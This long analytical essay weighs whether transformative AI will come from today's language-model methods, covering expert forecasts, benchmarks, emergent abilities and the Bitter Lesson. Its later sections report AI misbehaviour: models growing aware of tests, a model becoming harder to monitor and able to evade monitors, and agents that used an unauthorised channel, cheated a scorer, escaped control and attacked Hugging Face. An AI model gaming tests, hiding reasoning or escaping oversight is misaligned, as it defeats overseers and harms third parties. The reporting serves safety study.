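Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student but are more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also design training tasks with the public tests in mind, so scores rise faster than the models' usefulness.

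Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement. He suggests that a five-year-old can recognise cars well enough to drive after seeing very little of the world. But our ancestors had no use for mathematics or programming, and people still learn both from far fewer examples than models need, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning. He says he has ideas about how it works but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He also allows that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

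Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", even if the companies that use them earn enormous revenues. He thinks a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away (between 2030 and 2045, counting from late 2025). He imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a doctor or a programmer. Companies would release it before it had mastered its work, and its copies would come to differ as they gained experience in different jobs. He thinks today's products mislead people into imagining a finished mind that already knows how to do every job.

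Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers large language models a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a July talk in which he explained this view and why he left Meta to build "world models" at his startup, AMI. A world model learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings, so that a system can try out plans before acting. In November, Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 self-driving car (one that can drive anywhere a person could), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes his point that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

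LeCun thinks success with text and symbols misleads people about how close AI is to handling the physical world. Driving may not be his best example. One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Sutskever's point about evolution also weakens the example. LeCun doesn't seem to expect a quick replacement either, since he estimated in 2024 that his own research plan would take a decade or more.

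François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has argued since 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and the experience it gets. On this view, a high score on any task that developers can train a system for is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a handful of examples.

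### What today's successes are evidence of

These critics all accept that language models can do a great deal, so the dispute is partly about how much further progress to infer from that. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to settle this dispute. Demski thought superintelligence might well be only a few years away, while Benson-Tilsen argued that people shouldn't be confident it will arrive within ten years.

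Benson-Tilsen thinks a powerful mind requires many ideas about how to learn. Evolution found them through a very long and varied search, and people have found only a few. He distinguishes between copying an idea and arriving at it independently, even if someone else had it first. He suggests that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it. He doesn't think language models do this. He therefore asks why anyone should infer from AI's success at more and more tasks that it will soon succeed at tasks that are truly new.

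Demski had started by extrapolating from a rough grading of past models, in which GPT-1 (2018) wrote like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4 (2023) like an undergraduate, and Claude 3 Opus (2024) like a graduate student. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would not be a coincidence, because people wrote the training data. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

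He then offered a different one, based on how developers had dealt with limits in the past:

| Training | Roughly what limits the model |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining on text | What people can write in large amounts |
| Added human feedback (ChatGPT, 2022) | What people can recognise as a good answer |
| Added tasks that a program can score (o1, 2024) | What a program can check, and how far the skills carry over to other tasks |

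Each change raised the limit, and the last two came less than two years apart. Demski expects more such changes. This argument is still inductive, but it relies on developers' record of removing obstacles rather than on a list of tasks that models can do.

He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, transformers matched GPT-2. So transformers can learn a language without internet-sized data. But GPT-2 was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and matching it doesn't show that a transformer can learn medicine or research as efficiently as a person.

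An audience member at a related live debate objected that Demski could suggest a fix for every known weakness and still run into others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. Demski added that they don't have to fix everything themselves, because once AI is good enough at the skills needed for AI research, it can help fix the rest.

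Demski's last point is a problem for anyone who infers from language models' weaknesses that a new method is needed. Even if Sutskever and Benson-Tilsen are right that models learn worse than people, enough compute and practice might make up for the difference, and developers could then build transformative AI from language models. The resulting system would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a 2026 model, including the weaknesses these critics describe.

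### Two tests from 2026

The critics made several of their claims in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Two results are directly relevant to whether current methods can deal with new problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest version of Chollet's test. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September.

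On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls its input and memory. The 63% came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies' models, and the 99.9% from one with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI took the higher score as proof that Astra had all but solved the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison and doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but customers use a model together with its software, so the higher score may be closer to what the complete system can do.

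Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods can't cope with unfamiliar problems, though it is less of a problem for Sutskever's view. The foundation keeps the scored environments from the public, but after March every company knew what kind of game to expect and could train on thousands of similar ones. The rise might therefore come from better learning or just from more practice, and only a new kind of test could distinguish the two.

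A more surprising result came in mathematics on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

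*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's formulation of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. This is very strong evidence that the classical hypothesis is true. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, but the certificate doesn't cover that.

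Mathematicians have not finished assessing the proof, however. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (December 2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. In any case, the institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards the prize, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

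Claude's share of the work is less certain than the proof, because the only first-hand account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. In that account, as IBTimes Australia describes it, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's doubts could argue that the truly original step was choosing the approach, which Alpöge did. But mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 160 years, and what Claude added is hard to describe as copying.

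Byrnes had used this problem as an example in 2025, in response to the argument that if a much better AI method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a large prize, and that a hard problem can still have a simple solution. An answer can still exist for a long time before anyone finds it. But Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain research tools, comparable to programming software, and would never become independent researchers. Alpöge's account doesn't fit that prediction well. If a language model can help settle a question this old, it might also help find the new method.

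The proof is weaker evidence against the arguments about learning. A computer can check a Lean proof exactly, so mathematics is better suited than almost any other subject to training on tasks that a program can score. Demski had complained that models' proofs often quietly assumed what they were supposed to prove, and Lean would reject such a proof immediately. Most research has no such check. In Anthropic's own biology exercise, Fable 5.2 saved experts weeks of work but often misjudged which ideas were new. The proof also doesn't show how much data or computation Claude needed, which is what Sutskever and Chollet care about.

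Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a much stronger conclusion. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps between AI and people "are no longer intelligence" but know-how in particular fields, "plumbing, and experimentation". Wang argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will clearly be able to automate it. He assumes that what is hard for people is a good guide to what is hard for AI, but LeCun's examples give reason to doubt this. AI research also depends on slow and expensive experiments, whose results are often harder to interpret than a proof checker's output.

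It isn't certain that current methods produced the proof, either. Anthropic hasn't published how it trained the internal model. According to ETV Bharat, the company said in August that it didn't expect the methods Claude was using on the problem to lead to a proof. If a developer can be that wrong about its own model three months ahead, outsiders should be cautious about saying what language models will never do.

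### How long the transformer might lead

Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander used in his essay for Astral Codex Ten, gives an estimate of when a successor to the transformer might come that doesn't depend on who is right about language models. Its formula rests on one assumption, that today is a random moment in the transformer's time as the leading method.

If the transformer has led for t years and will lead for T years in total, and today is a random moment in that period, then t ÷ T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The transformer will lead for at least s more years if T is at least t + s, meaning that t ÷ T is at most t ÷ (t + s). The chance of that is t ÷ (t + s). With t = 9, the transformer has a 75% chance of leading for at least three more years and about a 64% chance of leading for at least five, so the chance of a successor is 25% within three years and about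 36% within five.

How much today's AI systems show about transformative AI depends heavily on what sort of advance people think AI needs. Alexander compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and asks how recent a common ancestor language models and human-level AI will share. The answer differs greatly among the advances he lists.

| Next advance as large as | Date of that advance | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
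| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2024 | 60% | 71% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback | 2022 | 43% | 56% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 25% | 36% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16% | 24% |
| Multi-layer neural networks | 1967 | 5% | 8% |

LeCun wants to replace language models but keep deep learning, so his view fits best in the transformer row. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, so his view might belong in the deep learning row or even the one below it.

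There are good reasons to doubt that the question is being asked at a random moment. People are asking about the transformer's successor now because the transformer has become so successful. The list of advances was also drawn up in hindsight and includes only ideas that led to language models. Someone who applied the formula in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, would have given even odds of an equally large advance by 1985. By Alexander's own dates, it came in 2010. The formula allows for long waits, so this one doesn't refute it, but it does show how misleading a single estimate can be.

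Research effort may also be a better measure than calendar years, since the next nine years will contain more research than the last nine if effort keeps growing. For example, if effort grew by 30% a year, a formula based on effort would put the chance of a successor within five years at 75% instead of 36%. But the easiest ideas may already have been found. Alexander thinks these two effects have roughly cancelled out in the past, so large advances came at fairly steady intervals.

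As in the earlier Bayes example, replacing a 5% chance of arrival through a new method with the Lindy figure weakens the inference from "soon" to "similar". Suppose the odds that current methods suffice start out even, and that if they do suffice, transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years. If it does arrive in that window, the probability that it uses current methods falls from 92% to 63% with the Lindy figure. Allowing for a two-year delay between a new method's discovery and its full-scale use raises that probability to 71%, and a four-year delay raises it to 86%.

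The inference is therefore weak if Byrnes's estimate of two years or less is right, because the delay would be short. It is stronger if slow improvement lengthens the delay, as Greenblatt expects. It is stronger still if AI needs many new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen argues, because the next advance as large as the transformer probably won't be enough. Alexander expects a new method to start where language models stop and to improve at about the same rate, whereas Byrnes thinks existing trends in compute and performance would no longer apply.

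### Evolutions and true shifts

People who say that AI needs "something new" may mean different things. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods aren't enough for human-level AI. But they think developing those methods further could supply much of what is missing. Their examples include models that keep learning after release, models with nearly unlimited context, and agents that make reliable decisions in interactive environments. They expect some of these advances to be necessary. Large groups of researchers are already working on all of them with full-size models.

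They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network. These might make AI use data or energy far more efficiently, perhaps with chips that imitate neurons. They expect such shifts mainly if further development of the current method reaches a limit.

By this standard, Sutskever's human-like learner could turn out to be either an evolution or a shift. Teaching a language model to learn on the job would be an evolution, even though the result would differ greatly from a 2026 model. Genewein and colleagues count it as an evolution when a system learns an internal model of its surroundings, but they give a move to explicit world models as an example of a possible shift. They draw the line partly by how many people already work on an idea, so one could go from being a shift to an evolution simply because large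 companies took it up.

Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for the idea that pretraining and fine-tuning can achieve a lot, because a network that predicts a wide enough range of data has to learn the patterns behind it. But they call these arguments inconclusive and accept that fundamental shortcomings could still become apparent in the near future. They are confident enough to describe likely evolutions of current methods in some detail, but they consider predicting true shifts and their effects "near impossible". They still think such shifts should be considered, and they recommend studying the limits that would apply to superintelligence under any method.

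## The view that the same methods will produce a different kind of system

Even if developers build transformative AI with current methods, it may not be much like the models of 2026. People who take this view think that further training, small additions to the design or large groups of cooperating agents could change AI's behaviour so much that studies of present models would mislead, even if nothing replaces the large pretrained network.

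### "More is different"

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made the general argument in a series of blog posts in 2022. He drew on the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that a change in quantity can bring about a change in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Some of these changes are sudden, as with uranium, and others are gradual. Nearly everyone in a small population has to farm, but as it grows, more people take up other trades. Steinhardt thought both sorts of change were common in AI, so anyone who predicts its future only by extending trends should expect to be surprised.

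He gave four examples from the field's history:

- Cheaper storage made it practical, by the 1990s, for computers to learn from large collections of data.
- More compute made very deep neural networks practical in about 2015.
- In 2020, large language models turned out to be able to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to do so.
- In 2021, researchers described small networks that got every training problem right after 1,000 steps but failed on almost all new ones. After about 100,000 steps the networks suddenly began to solve new problems too.

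The gaps between these changes were getting shorter, so Steinhardt concluded that trends would break more and more often, though he admitted that he had probably picked recent and memorable cases. Cheaper storage and faster chips led people to adopt new methods, so those examples support the new-method answer at least as well as this one. Only the prompting and late-learning examples show an existing method producing something unexpected.

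Steinhardt didn't reject trends altogether. He thought experimental findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the original experiments, and he later used trends to forecast what language models would be like in 2030.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

For the next few years, much of the debate was about particular skills. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models, and gave dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved abruptly. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped only when its training compute exceeded about 10²³ FLOP. A researcher with access only to smaller models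 would have concluded that step-by-step reasoning was useless, but every leading system now depends on it.

One of their cases shows that a weakness does not prove the need for a new method. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but about eight times the compute, later did better than guessing without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

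In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10, so as p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, that chance goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers would therefore see a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

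Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this in several ways. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored a Google model's answers with a rule that took into account the probability the model gave the right option, the jumps disappeared. They also tested GPT-3 models on many more arithmetic problems and found that even the small ones did slightly better than chance.

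Later work showed that scoring rules explain only some of the jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining error instead of size. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until this error fell below a threshold, even when the researchers gave partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that partial-credit scoring smooths out some jumps but not others.

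Part of the explanation seems to be luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, varying only their size and the random choices made in training. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that had learned a general way to add and one that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

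Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar within single training runs. They trained language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never learned the sequence task, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. A skill appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before then gave it most of the skill.

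The chance that a model has a skill can therefore rise smoothly with size, even though any one model either has it or doesn't. This makes it hard to forecast which skills the next flagship model will have, since a company can't afford to train its largest model ten times to see how the results vary. But these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and random differences between runs may matter less in a system so large that nearly every run learns the skill.

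The dispute was about whether abilities appear suddenly, but Steinhardt's argument doesn't depend on that. A smooth improvement can still change what a system is good for. If a task has 1,000 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of finishing it. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 37%, and at 99.99% it is about 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the change in practice is less extreme. Still, modest gains in reliability could turn an assistant that someone has to check every few minutes into one that can work alone for a week.

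Developers could also scale AI systems much further before the end of 2031. Among the skills Wei and colleagues list, those that needed only a few examples in the prompt first appeared over a roughly 200-fold range of training compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, another 200-fold increase would take a little over two years.

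### More reinforcement learning

Developers are also changing how they divide compute between the stages of training. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or even more. The broad method is the same as it was a few years ago, but the balance between its stages is very different.

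In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why this could change behaviour. Earlier chatbots were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or answers that people had judged. When a program scores only the final answer, training no longer directly pushes a model to reason as a person would. Older experiments found that language models trained this way can drift away from readable English.

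More training can also make models better at recognising tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that signs of evaluation awareness (a model's recognising that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. This is good evidence that the property can change without a new method, though other runs may go differently.

As with Mythos 5.2, a good result is harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers detect this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, partly by reading the model's reasoning. If that reasoning became less informative, the measured rate of evaluation awareness could fall while the actual rate kept rising.

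### Small additions that remove a useful property

Researchers rely on some properties of current models that nobody designed to help research, and a developer might remove one while trying to improve something else. Readable reasoning is the best-documented example.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's chain of thought is often informative. The first is that a transformer needs it to solve hard problems. The network passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer, so the text serves as its working memory. The second is that models learn from human writing and tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to. This second reason is less dependable, because training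 can change the habit without making the model any worse at its work.

They describe four ways in which this could stop working:

- Much more reinforcement learning on final answers could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
- Developers might train the reasoning itself to be shorter or more presentable, so that it no longer reflects how the model reached its answer.
- Training the final answers to look good could have the same effect indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the reasoning.
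- A new architecture could let the model do long reasoning internally, as strings of numbers, without writing it out.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer). Drift would mainly reduce legibility, while internal reasoning would mainly reduce coverage. A loss of coverage is harder to notice because the remaining text could still be clear.

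Evidence from GPT-6 Astra suggests that the problem has begun. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths of output. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9% on OpenAI's measure.

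Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also uses a looped transformer, which can run its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. More of the reasoning can then happen between tokens, so less of it has to be written down. Developers still pretrain a looped transformer and then apply reinforcement learning, and it is still a transformer, so by most definitions this is a small change.

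It isn't clear how much of the decline the looping caused. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. They weren't necessarily worried about its effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

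OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but it based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them. It saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can become harder to monitor even as its behavior improves, though the improvement is then harder to confirm.

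Today a developer tests a model, fixes its parameters and sells it, so the customer uses the same network that the testers examined. That would no longer be true if the model kept learning after release. Genewein and colleagues consider both such learning and nearly unlimited memory likely developments of current methods. A model might store its memories outside the network and look them up when needed.

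Either addition would make a system card less useful. Suppose a company released a million copies of a model, and each learned from a different employer. The company's tests would describe the copies only as they were at release. External memory would have a milder effect, because the copies would still share the same network but act on different information. There is little direct evidence of how much such copies would come to differ, since leading models still keep fixed parameters after release.

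### Many agents

A group of agents can do things that no test of a single agent would reveal. The clearest example so far is from July 2026, when agents escaped OpenAI's control during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how they did this together. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that about 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they began using a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they found a general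 way to cheat on the test, then cooperated for days to get the scorer to accept it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent on its own has no other agents to exchange messages with, so no test of one agent could have shown this cooperation. Rare behaviour is also much more likely to appear in a large group. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would discover a trick by itself. Someone who tests 20 agents separately has about a 2% chance of seeing it. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 70%, and that agent can then tell the rest through a message board.

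The incident doesn't show that the group caused the bad behaviour. Training may have taught each agent to pursue a high score by any available means, in which case the message board only made the agents more effective. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look into the causes of serious incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour or whether it emerged suddenly. If training was responsible, careful tests of single agents might have given some warning.

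Genewein and colleagues think that much larger groups could become more capable than any of their members, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from their members' different skills. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but it is an open question whether they differ enough, even with different instructions, to benefit from a mix of skills. They can also exchange information far faster than people can, so a single agent could direct a huge organisation without layers of managers. Such a group might pursue aims that none of its members has, as companies sometimes do.

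### Why calendar time may mislead

If AI speeds up AI research, a few years may be long enough for much to change, which would weaken the argument that an early arrival favours current methods. If research went five times as fast, two years would bring as much change as ten years at the old pace, which is the time from AlexNet in 2012 to ChatGPT in 2022.

A careful study of AlexNet, which only classified photographs, would have shown that neural networks improve with more data and compute, which was still true of ChatGPT. But it would have revealed nothing about prompts, human feedback or chatbots' tendency to make up facts. METR estimates that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.9. That is far below five, but if it applied to the whole field, five years would still bring as much change as nine and a half years without AI's help.

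Karnofsky's nearcast has a related problem, because it puts transformative AI about a year away in a world that has changed little. This implies a very fast transition, which he called a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. A slower transition would give AI more time to change how people do research before the decisive system arrived. The assumption of a familiar world would then fit the start of the transition much better than its end.

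There are two good reasons to give this argument less weight, although neither refutes it. The first is that ten years' worth of ideas produced in two years wouldn't come with ten years' worth of new hardware. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years but only sixteenfold in two. Getting from AlexNet to ChatGPT took both new ideas and much more compute, so two years of accelerated research might produce many improvements to existing designs without another change that large.

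The other is that the speed-up may not last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for self-improving AI quickly becoming vastly more intelligent than people relies on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't adequately supported. The claim that there will be a steady fivefold speed-up is much weaker than the one he criticises, but it also requires AI to improve at finding new ideas at least as fast as they become harder to find.

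### Which properties are likely to last

People who expect continuity can reply that much has stayed the same. Wei and colleagues cite findings that a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. The leading models of both 2020 and 2026 are large transformers pretrained mostly to predict text. They are expensive to build, have uneven abilities and don't learn after release. Steinhardt's examples are all cases where something changed, and he gave no matching list of properties that could have changed but didn't.

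Judging whether a property will last requires knowing how hard it would be to remove and whether anyone has a reason to remove it, as well as whether it has persisted so far. A property is sturdy if changing it would require companies to replace most of what they have built, and fragile if one developer could make a better product by changing it in its next model. The table applies this test to the six properties that make up an AI system's character.

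| Property | Likely to last? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How developers train it | Sturdy | Companies have built their software, chips and expertise around pretraining and reinforcement learning, though the balance between the two can shift |
| What it costs, and who can pay | Sturdy for building a leading model, fragile for using one | Leading models need enormous compute, but the price of a given test score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023 |
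| Where it is strong and weak | Unevenness is sturdy, particular weaknesses are fragile | Training works best where a program can score the result, but developers work hard on known weaknesses |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Fragile | It depends on the architecture and on what training rewards, and reasoning internally may be more efficient |
| Whether it learns after release | Fragile | Many large research groups are trying to add this, and customers would want it |
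| Whether people use one assistant or many agents | Fragile | Developers can run more copies without training a new model, and falling prices encourage it |

Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly, so it is safer for a plan to rely only on AI being worse at some things than at others. A plan that relied on AI being bad at unfamiliar games, for example, would already have failed after ARC-AGI-3 scores rose during 2026.

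Safety research on how to supervise transformative AI usually depends on readable reasoning, fixed parameters or a small number of agents, and developers have reasons to change all of these. Predictions about which companies will build transformative AI, or roughly how much compute they will need, can rely mostly on the properties that are likely to last.

Learning after release is the hardest feature to classify. Every generation of leading language models has lacked it despite obvious demand, so its absence has been about as persistent as anything else in the table. It may be very difficult to build. But researchers can't count on that difficulty lasting until 2031, and once one company solves the problem, its competitors will have a strong reason to follow.

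## Why methods that use large compute came to dominate

Building a leading model seems likely to remain expensive because the methods used need enormous compute. Researchers explain the success of these methods in several ways, and what to expect next depends on which explanation is right. If compute-heavy methods came to dominate because they learn better, their successor will probably need large compute too. But if they succeeded because they happened to suit the chips that companies could buy, different chips could make a cheaper rival possible.

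### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective by a large margin. In his account, most researchers work as if their compute will stay the same, which leaves them few ways to improve a program except building in human knowledge of the task. This helps for a while, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, compute becomes far cheaper and a simpler method that can use it performs better.

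He thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can keep using more compute more or less indefinitely. In search, a program examines many possible actions and their consequences. In learning, it adjusts itself in response to data or experience. Neither requires anyone to add knowledge by hand each time computers get faster.

In chess, many researchers tried to write programs that understood the game as people do. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied instead on deep search with special hardware. A search program considers each legal move, each reply, and so on. If a typical position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining about 810,000 sequences, and looking five ahead means about 24 million. Each extra move therefore takes roughly 30 times as much computation, though the real factor is lower because well-designed programs skip many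 sequences. The programmer doesn't have to learn anything new about chess to search further ahead.

Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers first put great effort into using human knowledge of the game to reduce the search their programs needed. Sutton says this work turned out to be irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than in chess. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is without playing the game out to the end.

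Speech recognition is a useful example from outside games. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, many entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and use statistics to find the sequence that best explains the recording. The statistical entrants did much more computation and won. Deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge and even more computation, later replaced their methods.

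These are Sutton's own examples, so they may not be typical. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* describes two later studies that support him. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found "strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. The other found that general methods for stabilising training improved reinforcement learning more than techniques designed specifically for it.

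One objection is that the winning systems still contain human knowledge. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which looks for the same small pattern at every position in an image. This design relies on the human insight that an object remains the same object when it moves within the image. You On AI's *The Bitter Lesson*, an online guide, reports that some historians think scaled-up systems absorbed human knowledge more than they defeated it. This makes the lesson less dramatic, but most of Sutton's advice still holds, because he recommends building in ways of learning, and convolution is arguably one.

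Another objection is that search and learning may suit only some problems. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, an economist's commentary on the essay, accepts that scale has kept winning but asks which problems suit these methods well enough for this to continue. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can produce its own training games. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by AI researchers, argues that few other domains will allow significant improvement through self-play. It calls code generation a possible exception and language translation a poor candidate. The Riemann hypothesis proof supports the view that search and learning work where a computer can check the results, as it can in both mathematics and Go.

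A third difficulty is that the essay attributes everything to falling prices, which no longer explain most of the growth in compute. Under Moore's law, computer chips become about 32 times more efficient in ten years, which is far short of the roughly millionfold growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Most of the difference has come from larger budgets and more specialised chips, and a company can't keep increasing its budget at such a rate forever.

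People also disagree about whether language models are consistent with Sutton's advice. They learn with a very general method and improve with compute, as he recommended. But Sutton wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a network pretrained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. He has since expressed doubts about language models, and You On AI reports that he thinks the current approach falls short of that standard.

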